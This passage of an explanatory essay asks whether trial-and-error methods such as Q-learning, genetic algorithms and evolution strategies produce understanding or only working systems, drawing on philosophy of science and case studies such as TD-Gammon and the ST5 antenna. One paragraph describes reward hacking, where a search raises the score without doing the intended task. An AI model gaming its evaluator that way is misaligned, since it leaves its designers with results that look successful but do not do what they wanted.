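# Whether model-free learning and evolutionary search can yield understanding as well as working systems

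## What are model-free learning and evolutionary search, and what counts as understanding?

Model-free reinforcement learning and evolutionary search are two families of methods for building systems by trial and error. A computer generates candidates, a procedure scores them, and the high-scoring ones shape what the computer generates next. Researchers have used these methods to make game-playing programs, robot controllers, circuit designs and algorithms. Neither method requires anyone to know why a candidate scores well, so a system can work before anyone can explain how.

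People have long used treatments that work before they could completely explain them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, suggest labelling such results "verified but not yet understood" and giving priority to research that explains them. Trial-and-error methods in computing can produce many results of this kind. How far these methods get without a theory, and whether people can work out the theory afterwards, depends partly on what information the methods use and partly on what counts as understanding.

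### An agent on a grid

In reinforcement learning a program, the *agent*, acts in some environment and receives numbers in return. At each step it observes a *state*, picks an *action* and gets a *reward*. The rule by which it picks an action from what it observes is its *policy*, and learning means changing the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to check by hand, a grid in which each cell has a name and a reward:

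| Column a | Column b | Column c | Column d | Column e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: 0 | b1: 2 | c1: 1 | d1: −1 | e1: 1 |
| a2: 1 | b2: 1 | c2: 2 | d2: 0 | e2: 2 |
| a3: 3 | b3: −5 | c3: 4 | d3: 3 | e3: 1 |
| a4: 1 | b4: −2 | c4: 4 | d4: 1 | e4: 2 |
| a5: 1 | b5: 1 | c5: 2 | d5: 1 | e5: 1 |

The agent starts in the top left cell, a1, and can only move right or down. It collects the reward in every cell it enters, and the run ends when it steps off the grid. The state is the name of the cell, and a policy is a list of 25 entries, one move for each cell. The best possible total is 17. One path that reaches it is right, down, right, down, down, right, right, down, which avoids the −5 and collects both 4s.

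Even this grid has 2²⁵ policies, over 33 million. According to the *Evolutionary Algorithms* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a very small game with 250 states has more policies than the universe has particles. Trying every policy is therefore impractical, and the methods differ in how they choose what to try next.

### With a model and without one

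A person who can see the table above can solve the grid on paper, without making a move. They start from the bottom right corner, work backwards, and write in each cell the best total still available from there. This method is *model-based* because it relies on an explicit model of the environment, which gives the next state and the reward for each state and action. A person can supply the model, or the program can estimate it from experience.

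A *model-free* method doesn't use a model of the environment. The agent finds out that it loses five points at b3 by moving there, and it improves its policy, or its estimate of how good each move is, directly from runs like that. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) make the same distinction in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and note that model-free methods need a large number of samples. Another disadvantage is that an agent acting in the environment normally can't take back a bad move, whereas a planner can do so inside its model, as Moriarty and colleagues note.

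AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, is strictly speaking model-based, though it is often cited as a triumph of model-free learning. Its developers gave it the rules of each game, which are a perfect model of the game, and it uses them to search through possible continuations before it moves. It had no human games to copy and no human theory about how to play well, but that is different from having no model.

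"Model-free" describes only the learning method. A neural network that learned without an explicit model may still contain information that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Such information is called a *world model*, and finding out whether a given system has one takes experiments.

### Q-learning and policy gradients

The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. The number is its current estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each move it corrects one entry:

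new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it is now in, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81 now. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves.

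Suppose the old estimate of a move's value is 2, the move earns a reward of 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 more than the old estimate. The agent adds half of this difference to the old estimate, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.75.

The agent learns only by repeating this update, which gradually carries a reward at the end of a run back through the table to the moves that led to it. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge on the correct values if the table has an entry for every pair and the agent keeps updating all of them. Large problems have far too many pairs for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead, as in the Deep Q-Network, and the proof no longer applies.

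On the grid, with no discounting, the finished table holds 17 for moving right from the start and 16 for moving down. An agent with this table plays perfectly. A person looking at the grid can see that right is better because both moves can lead to b2 and b1 is worth one point more than a2. The table contains the two totals but not the reason one is higher.

Policy-gradient methods are also model-free, but they adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. The policy is usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities for each action, say 50% right and 50% down. The agent plays many runs, and the training program shifts the network's parameters so that moves followed by higher-than-usual total rewards become more probable. To do this, it uses the runs to estimate the slope of the expected total reward with respect to the parameters, then changes the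 parameters slightly in the direction that increases it. This suits problems where the action is a continuous quantity, such as the torque of a motor, because the program doesn't have to find the best of infinitely many actions. The distinction from Q-learning is blurred because many policy-gradient methods also train a value estimate to make the slope estimate less noisy.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

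Evolutionary search drops the move-by-move bookkeeping. It keeps a population of candidates, varies them and selects by score. Genetic algorithms are the classic family.

Imagine a box with six switches and a meter. A candidate is a string of six bits, 1 for on and 0 for off. The meter counts the switches that are on, but the algorithm gets only the reading.

The algorithm starts with four random strings and scores them: 111001 gets 4, 010011 gets 3, 100100 gets 2 and 000010 gets 1. Then it selects parents. A common rule makes the chance of selection proportional to the score, so the chances here are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. In this example, the draw pairs the best string with the second best, and then the best again with the third. For each pair, the algorithm picks a random point, cuts both strings there and swaps the tails, which is called *crossover*. Finally, it occasionally flips a random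 bit, which is called *mutation*. In this generation, mutation changes one child from 010001 to 110001.

| Parents | Cut after | Children | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111001 and 010011 | third bit | 111011 and 110001 (after mutation) | 5 and 3 |
| 111001 and 100100 | second bit | 110100 and 101001 | 3 and 3 |

The average reading has risen from 2.5 to 3.5 and the best from 4 to 5. The four children replace their parents, and the cycle starts again.

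The same procedure works on the grid if the string has one letter, R or D, for each of the 25 cells, and the score is the total that the policy collects. Moriarty and colleagues print five such policies, which score 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16; a population in practice usually has 100 to 1,000. Their comparison with Q-learning concerns how each method assigns credit for a result. Moving down from b2 is a mistake because it lands on the −5. Q-learning lowers the entry for that move. The genetic algorithm scores only whole policies, so it removes the bad move indirectly, because policies that contain it tend to do poorly and leave fewer offspring. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents describes this as a very wasteful use of experience, which seems fair. In exchange, the algorithm needs only one number per candidate, and a candidate can be anything that a computer can encode,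 vary and score, not just a policy.

Evolution strategies change the variation step. The candidate is a list of real numbers, typically the weights of a neural network, and there is normally no crossover. The program adds random noise to a central candidate to produce a batch of offspring, scores them, and moves the centre towards the best. Bai and colleagues describe two refinements. CMA-ES also adapts the size and shape of the noise, and natural evolution strategies use the scores to estimate the direction that would raise them, which makes the method similar to policy gradients. In genetic programming, the candidates are themselves programs, often represented as trees, and crossover swaps branches between them.

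More recent systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use a language model to vary programs. The search software gives the model some earlier programs that scored well and prompts it for an improved one, which a test program then runs and scores. The edits are no longer blind, because the model was trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics. It can even give a reason for each change in plain English. But selection still depends on the score, so a program that scores well survives even if the reason given for the change is bad.

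### What the methods need

All of these methods need a way to score candidates, here called the *evaluator*. The term covers the reward function in reinforcement learning, the fitness function in evolution and the test program in program search. Moriarty and colleagues list only one other requirement for evolutionary search, a way to encode candidates, and they warn that an arbitrary encoding will not work.

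None of the methods needs an explanation of the score. If someone replaced the meter on the box with one that measured the yield of a chemical reaction, the genetic algorithm's code would not have to change.

Because of this indifference, a search may raise the score without doing the intended task when the evaluator is a poor stand-in for what its designer wanted. This is called *reward hacking*. A candidate can also do well on the cases used in the search and badly on others. Success on new cases is *generalisation*, and it depends a good deal on *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a method favour some solutions over others before it is given any data. Such bias comes partly from the choice of encoding and partly from the choice of crossover operator, since cutting strings and swapping their tails tends to keep neighbouring bits together.

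### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Someone who notices that the meter counts the switches has a *theory of the problem*, a general account of the domain that predicts and explains cases not yet tried. This theory covers all 64 settings of the box, so there is no need to search.

An *account of the artefact* is a person's explanation of how one particular system gets its results. For example, someone might explain how a policy scores 17 on the grid by saying that it reaches column c in the second row and then goes down through the two 4s. A person can know this without knowing how to solve grids in general. Researchers in *interpretability*, who study what a trained system computes internally and try to describe it in terms people can follow, mostly aim for accounts of this kind.

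A world model is inside the system, or shows in its behaviour, and doesn't depend on any person. A chess program could have an excellent one while its owner knows nothing about chess. The distinction is easy to lose because "AlphaZero gave us an understanding of chess" and "AlphaZero understands chess" sound similar. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart likewise distinguishes between the kind of understanding, what is understood, and who or what understands it. The last may be a single person, a team that includes AI, or an AI system pursuing its own goals.

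*Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) defines technological understanding as the ability to use an artefact to realise a practical aim, with a more demanding version for those who design one. It also holds that technology which exploits a phenomenon always rests on an explanation of it, explicit or implicit, so a working artefact would already imply some understanding. The claim is hard to dispute for the paper's examples, MRI scanners and quantum computers, but it fits evolutionary search less well. The string 111011 exploits the meter, and nobody needed to explain the meter to find that string. A defender could answer that somebody understood the switches and wiring, or, where the search runs in a simulator, the physics that went into the simulator. That is true, but an explanation of the parts does not explain why this arrangement of them works.

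### De Regt's criterion

The philosopher Henk de Regt has written about scientific understanding, first with Dennis Dieks and later in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is self-consistent and draws on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation.

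His example, which Kitajima (2025) retells in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, is Ludwig Boltzmann's picture of a gas as a crowd of particles. When the gas is heated in a closed vessel, the particles move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Someone who can follow that reasoning understands something about gases even if they never compute a pressure. On this view, getting the same answer only by running a simulation gives them a correct prediction but no understanding yet.

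Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the skills of the people concerned. De Regt and Dieks (2003) stress in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that which theories are intelligible can change over time. A neural network description that nobody understands today might therefore become intelligible to people with better training or tools, even if the network doesn't change.

De Regt offers the criterion only as a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it may still be intelligible. The criterion has drawn a fair amount of criticism. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, concludes that it can't serve as a test of intelligibility, and that recognising consequences looks more like a manifestation of intelligibility than a condition for it. Mieke Boon would widen the idea to the ability to reason with a theory to solve relevant problems.

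For systems produced by trial and error, the most worrying objection is Kareem Khalifa's. Reviewing de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khalifa points out that just-so stories appear to meet de Regt's conditions for understanding. Such stories are easy to invent for an evolved circuit or a trained network. Someone can inspect the finished system, spot a pattern, and give an explanation that is consistent, easy to reason with and in line with everything already known about the system, but that may still be wrong. The obvious remedy is to ask for a prediction that the explanation could get wrong.

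### Three roles for AI

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) adopted de Regt's criterion and asked how computers can help meet it. They identified three roles for computers, based on the literature and accounts from dozens of scientists.

A computer can be a *computational microscope*, which provides information that experiments cannot yet obtain. For instance, simulations of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein changed how biologists saw the sugars attached to it. A computer can also be a *resource of inspiration*, which produces a surprising result and leaves people to work out the underlying idea. Or it could be an *agent of understanding* and do the generalising itself. The 2022 paper found no example of an agent of understanding, either in the literature or among the scientists asked.

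Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning fall mostly under inspiration. Krenn and colleagues suggest watching how genetic algorithms and learning agents work through a scientific problem, which they say researchers have rarely tried. In one of their best examples, a computer search for new quantum optics experiments found a set-up with considerably more entanglement (a correlation between particles that classical physics cannot produce) than anyone expected. The physicists worked out why, and can now use the principle without any computation.

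They also imagine a program that discovers the best battery material ever. The discovery would transform an industry, but it would not count as understanding if chemists could not use the underlying principles elsewhere. In 2022 they described AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, in much the same way, as a breakthrough but so far an oracle.

They propose two conditions for machine understanding, either of which would be enough. The machine can recognise the consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. They base a test on the second condition, in which a machine teaches a human student and a referee questions each of them separately. The machine passes if the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations. This ties the machine's understanding closely to the student's.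 Heidari and Mohseni think human understanding matters for another reason. If only machines understood the world, people would have control over things that they could neither contest nor correct. Krenn and Champion (2026) still list the effect of autonomous science on understanding as a topic researchers ought to study.

### Three tests

These writers disagree about a lot, but most judge understanding by what its holder can do. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues want to measure it in people, in machine-learning models and in people working with models. Their work and that of Krenn and colleagues suggest three things to ask of anyone who claims to understand a system that trial and error produced.

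One test of understanding is whether people can predict the result of an untried case before anyone runs it. Someone who has worked out that the meter counts the switches that are on will correctly predict that 101010 reads 3. This is de Regt's criterion with the added requirement that the prediction be correct. Prediction alone is weak evidence of understanding, because a statistical model fitted to past readings may also predict correctly, and Krenn and colleagues deny that interpolating between data points amounts to understanding. The test case should therefore differ in kind from the familiar ones, and the prediction should follow from the explanation.

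One test of understanding is whether a person can change the system on purpose. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) links de Regt's intelligibility to the ability to manipulate a model and to predict how its target would behave under other conditions. A person who wants the string 111011 to read exactly 4 turns off any one of the five switches that are on. The equivalent for a trained network is to name an internal component, predict what will happen without it, and then remove it. The prediction has to come first, because otherwise the person is tinkering until something works, as the search already did.

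One of the three tests is whether people can apply the idea to another problem without running the search again. The entanglement principle passes this test, but the imaginary battery material does not. *EurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in science, starts from a similar premise that a good mechanism accounts for the data at hand and also helps people understand a broader range of related phenomena, which a correct solution need not do. This test is probably the hardest of the three to pass, and also the hardest to mark, because an idea can work on one neighbouring problem by luck.

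A theory of the problem ought to pass all three tests. An account of one artefact can do well on prediction and deliberate change but fail to apply to other artefacts, because it may describe a quirk of that one. World models need separate treatment because researchers can apply the prediction test to the system itself, by checking whether its internal states anticipate what the environment will do next. A system can pass that test without any person learning anything.

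## Can trial and error build capable systems without a theory of the problem?

At least one process of trial and error has produced general intelligence with no theory behind it. Natural selection varied organisms and kept those that left more offspring, and after a few billion years there were human brains. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both concluded from this that people could build human-level AI within this century. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the reasoning as a list of premises to see which ones need support. Their version for genetic algorithms runs roughly as follows:

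1. Human intelligence is a product of natural selection.
2. If natural selection managed this, the task can't be especially hard for evolutionary processes.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much search as natural selection carried out.
4. Therefore, people will before long be able to produce human-level intelligence by running genetic algorithms.

Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1. In a looser version of the argument, premise 3 is only that a problem blind evolution could solve can't be extremely difficult for engineers. This is easier to believe, but it has less to do with trial and error, because the engineers might succeed by first working out a theory of intelligence. It also requires an independent reason for optimism about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough of that optimism doesn't need the evolutionary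 argument.

### The computing cost of evolution

Shulman and Bostrom tested premise 3 by counting neurons. They left out the evolution of basic biochemistry, since computers run on electricity and don't need a metabolism, and started with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to account for all other animals with brains.

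To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to simulate these 10²⁵ neurons at a billion times their natural speed. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so the simulation would need 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second. A biologically realistic model takes about a thousand times more, and the most detailed ones take thousands of times more again. The paper's estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although the least demanding neuron model it mentions would put the bottom of the range nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, so a century of progress at that rate would bring the fastest supercomputer to about 10³¹, still far short of 10³⁷.

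On the other hand, natural selection was a very inefficient way to search for intelligence. It didn't select for intelligence in particular, and much of the selection went into things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems. It also keeps producing mutations that are reliably lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, and could give the candidates intelligence tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom didn't know whether the gain in efficiency would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they doubted it would be enough to save the premise.

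Some of these reductions in computation, such as skipping lethal mutations, require no theory of intelligence. But designing a smooth series of intelligence tests requires at least some idea of what intelligence consists of and which abilities come first. So the less computation the search needs, the less it resembles natural selection, which operated without that knowledge.

### Observers only exist where evolution succeeded

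Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, as people on Earth do, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. This is an *observation selection effect*.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, if it lands heads, and a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000, if it lands tails. One of these people, who knows all this, discovers that their room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

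Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly picked from all observers of their kind. With heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and with tails only 1% of people are, so finding oneself in one of those rooms favours heads by 100 to 1 and the probability of heads is 100/101. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before they learn their room number. Learning the number exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

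The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Under this assumption, someone who began undecided should favour easy evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, which outweighs almost all other considerations. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. The Self-Sampling Assumption alone gives no such boost, since every evolved observer lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, whether intelligence evolves easily or not.

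Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, so anyone who relies on self-sampling alone needs evidence that this selection effect could not have produced. Intelligence in other lineages is such evidence, because nothing guarantees that observers will find it there. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever on separate branches too. So it probably didn't take extraordinary luck to get from primitive nervous systems to fairly clever animals. It may still have taken luck to get nervous systems in the first place, or to get from a crow's abilities to a human's.

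The timing of human evolution is another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where evolution completes many such steps, it usually finishes shortly before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Humans appeared with perhaps a billion years to spare, which suggests that there were fewer than eight hard steps. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one of them happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

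Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens premise 2 but doesn't refute it, which seems fair. Premise 3 is much weaker. Natural selection is good evidence that trial and error can produce intelligence without a theory, given a whole planet and possibly a great many planets, but it gives us little reason to think anyone has the resources to repeat the process.

### Sutton and Clune on the history of AI

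Researchers who favour search and learning also have a more practical argument, based on the history of their field. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Then progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a more general method that uses far more computation. Sutton's premise is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it do better over any period much longer than a typical research project. Sutton thinks that only search and learning can use arbitrarily large amounts.

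Sutton gives four examples of general methods beating systems built on human knowledge. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognisers beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors and similar features. Sutton infers that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

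This strong record supports a narrower claim than people sometimes take from it. People wrote the code for Kasparov's opponent, IBM's Deep Blue, by hand. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they understand all the relevant principles. So a program's makers can understand it even if it wins by search instead of human-like strategy. Sutton's four fields also have clear measures of success. A game has a winner, and people can supply correct transcripts for speech and labels for pictures. The lesson may not carry over to problems where nobody can say what a good answer looks like, or where each trial takes a lot of resources.

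Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, took the same trend further. He observed that most researchers are implicitly following a plan in which they discover the building blocks of intelligence and someone later puts them together. His "very partial" list of candidate blocks has more than 50 entries, and a block that works well with some of the others may not work with the rest. He proposed that researchers instead write an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn as much of the design as possible. It would have to search for network architectures, learning algorithms, and environments in which agents can usefully learn.

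Clune used natural selection as an existence proof and called it the only approach we can be certain works. He accepted that it took "unfathomable amounts of computation", so his proposal depends on finding a shortcut. He thought, with high uncertainty, that his path was more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, but he expected hand-designed systems to do better in the near to middle term.

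Clune argues against the simplest kind of trial and error. If someone tried to evolve intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests and breeding from the top scorers, all the bacteria would get zero, and the test would give no basis for choosing which to breed. A score can also be deceptive, meaning that the changes that raise it now lead away from the best solution. Clune notes that nobody would have invented the microwave oven by rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster, since it came out of work on radar, and he concludes that basic science is important. He proposes having algorithms generate the challenges as well as the agents, so that each challenge is within reach of some existing agent.

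Some of his historical evidence has held up less well than the rest. In 2019 he noted that automatically discovered network architectures held the records on two much-studied image benchmarks, and he expected automated search to replace hand design. But most leading language models since then have used the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google designed by hand in 2017.

Clune thought even a successful AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a complex machine whose inner workings nobody understood, so he wanted researchers to continue with the manual path even if his own succeeded first. People could then take the finished machines apart and find out which pieces were necessary.

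### Brooks's robots

People often cite *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) in support of the same view, though Brooks made a different claim. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT that operated without supervision in ordinary offices. The usual design at the time had a perception module that built a description of the world, a central module that reasoned about it, and an action module that carried out the plan. Brooks left out the central description. His robots ran several simple activities in parallel, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which connected sensing directly to movement.

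Brooks also argued from natural selection. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and perceive well, and a comparatively short time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning is fairly simple once movement and perception are in place. This inference has the same weakness as premise 2, because a late step that happened quickly on Earth could have been lucky, though the hard-steps model limits how many lucky steps there can have been.

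In the University at Buffalo's *Brooks*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, the main objection is that memory, reasoning and learning from advice all need concepts, and therefore representations. The notes also list a reply by the philosopher David Kirsh with the good title *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*

Even if Brooks was right, his robots don't show that engineers can do without a theory. The robots had no explicit model of the office, but his team designed each layer by hand and debugged it in the real world before adding the next, so the team had definite ideas about how a robot should avoid a wall.

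### Yudkowsky's objection

More than ten years before Sutton and Clune wrote, Yudkowsky (2008) attacked the hope that people could build AI without understanding intelligence. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he listed five popular plans: run neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, wait for the Internet to become complex enough, type in enormous numbers of common-sense facts, copy the brain part by part, or evolve an AI. He thought all five attracted people because nobody would have to find out how intelligence works.

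Yudkowsky granted that copying the brain and evolving an AI would both work with enough time and resources, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon and a simulation of a quintillion planets. One commenter objected that he underestimated evolutionary search, arguing that a genetic algorithm with crossover is faster than one that relies on mutation alone by a factor that grows with the square root of the genome's length. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution had taken on Earth, not on a calculation.

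He complained that building without insight is difficult and tedious, and that it leaves people unable to say what is possible. Alchemists memorised many facts about acids and still couldn't make gold. Once chemists had the theory, their work got much easier and they could tell what was possible.

He also thought that the plans encourage bad habits of thought. People who don't understand intelligence come to believe that it can't be understood, mistaking their own ignorance for a property of intelligence. They pick some huge resource, such as a quadrillion dollars, and imagine solving the problem by brute force. They also fail to challenge their rivals on the main question. Neural network researchers spent years cataloguing the faults of logic-based AI, but they couldn't ask its proponents to explain step by step how their programs would produce intelligence, because they had no such explanation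 for their own.

His last complaint is about safety. Someone who built an AI without understanding it would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome, and for all they knew, he wrote, it "would go out and slaughter orphans".

The best reply in the comments came from someone Yudkowsky calls Robin, presumably Robin Hanson, who founded the blog where the essay first appeared. He pointed out that some systems "can just be a mass of details", which people can master only by mastering the details. He added that anyone counting on future insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights turn up, and that the record so far was not encouraging. Another commenter said more bluntly that there are only so many short programs, and that not every problem has to be amenable to insight. Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and then, as a separate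 question, whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time.

Another commenter doubted that researchers must choose between insight and trial and error, since a researcher might need 10,000 failed programs before having the insight. When somebody complained that the essay was out of date because serious researchers had moved on to statistical learning, Yudkowsky largely agreed. He liked statistical methods because their users can often describe abstractly what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. This amounts to knowing the method's inductive bias, which is a much more modest requirement than having a theory of intelligence.

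### What the designers of working systems knew

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used search and learning to build several systems that help to settle parts of this argument.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, in 1992. Its neural network estimated each side's chances in a given position, and the program tried every legal play for its dice roll and picked the one that led to the best estimate. It played against itself, and after each move the training procedure shifted the estimate for the old position towards the estimate for the new one, much as in Q-learning. The program was not purely model-free, because it used the rules to look ahead, but no one labelled positions as good or bad for it. After 300,000 games, a version that received only the raw board was about as strong as the best existing programs, including an earlier one that Tesauro had trained on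 human experts' moves. He then added hand-made features from that earlier program. After 1.5 million training games, this version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Strong players have since changed how they play some opening rolls, after the program's choices turned out to be better than the accepted ones.

It wasn't clear why Tesauro's method worked so well. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair later produced a reasonable player with much cruder hill-climbing, in which a slightly altered network replaced the current one if it won a few games. They argued that much of the success came from backgammon itself, partly because the dice lead both sides into a wide variety of positions. If so, Tesauro had built a working system without a complete explanation of why his method suited the game.

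The antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites, which flew in 2006, looks like a bent paperclip. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center designed it by evolutionary search. Each candidate was a list of building instructions, such as extending the wire or turning it. A simulator calculated how the resulting shape would send and receive radio waves, and a fitness function compared the result with the mission's requirements. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the requirements changed too. The team altered the fitness function, ran the search again, and had a new design and a prototype in about four weeks. In the team's tests, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional antennas a contractor had designed for the mission.

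In 2013, DeepMind combined Q-learning with a neural network that took the screen of an Atari game as its input. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to NS-SHAFT Game Signal Control*, a later paper that applies similar methods to another game, reports that DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, and that the Deep Q-Network beat earlier methods on six games out of seven. In 2015, DeepMind extended the test to 49 games, and the network reached at least 75% of a human tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, an example of Clune's problem of sparse rewards, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before the first reward. Researchers now commonly use a set of 57 games and put the scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is representative human performance (DeepMind, 2020). DeepMind's Agent57, which added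 mechanisms for exploration, passed 100% on all 57 games in 2020, including Montezuma's Revenge.

More recently, researchers have started to search for the learning rule itself, which was one of Clune's proposals. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an automated process had found a rule that outperforms many human-designed ones.

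Normally a person writes the update rule as an equation. The 2025 team replaced the equation with a neural network, the *meta-network*, which uses an agent's predictions and rewards to determine what the agent should change. The agent also makes extra predictions with no preassigned meaning. The meta-network starts out random, so its first rule is useless. Hundreds of agents then learn by this rule, each in its own environment. The team's software uses their performance to estimate how to adjust the meta-network so that agents would learn better, makes the adjustment, and repeats the process. This search is much less blind than mutation and selection because each adjustment follows an estimated gradient.

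Disco57, the rule discovered by training on the 57 Atari games, also worked on two sets of environments not used in its discovery, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The team then added those two sets to the training to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more unfamiliar games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules beat the state of the art or were competitive with it on several benchmarks, and that the results improved as they used more varied and complex environments. The researchers could partly explain the artefact after it worked, when they examined the extra predictions and found that some anticipated large rewards and others anticipated how random the agent's future choices would be.

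Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve, its program-writing search system, to discover learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes one of the results, VAD-CFR, a new variant of regret minimisation. In regret minimisation, a player keeps shifting towards the actions that would have done better in the past. VAD-CFR changes how quickly it discounts past results depending on how volatile they are. AlphaEvolve's discoveries outperformed the best existing algorithms, and they use mechanisms that people would not find intuitive.

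These systems started from quite different amounts of knowledge:

| System | What the designers knew or supplied | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | The rules of backgammon and, for later versions, features that experts look for | How to judge a position accurately |
| ST5 antenna | The physics of antennas, in a simulator, and the mission's requirements | Which shape would meet the requirements |
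| Deep Q-Network | A network design suited to images, the possible joystick moves and the game's score | How to play any of the games |
| Disco57 and Disco103 | The method for adjusting the meta-network, its inputs and outputs, and the training environments | What agents should predict and how they should learn from it |
| VAD-CFR | Regret minimisation and a way to compare algorithms | Which changes would improve it |

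In all of these cases, the designers could score a candidate automatically without knowing what a good one would look like. This made up for the missing theory of how to play, how to shape the wire, or how to learn. None of the designers started from nothing, though. The antenna team had Maxwell's equations, one of the best theories in physics, but lacked a practical way to get from the equations to a shape. On problems of this size, then, people can build capable systems without a theory that would have told them the solution.

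### How Yudkowsky's claims have held up

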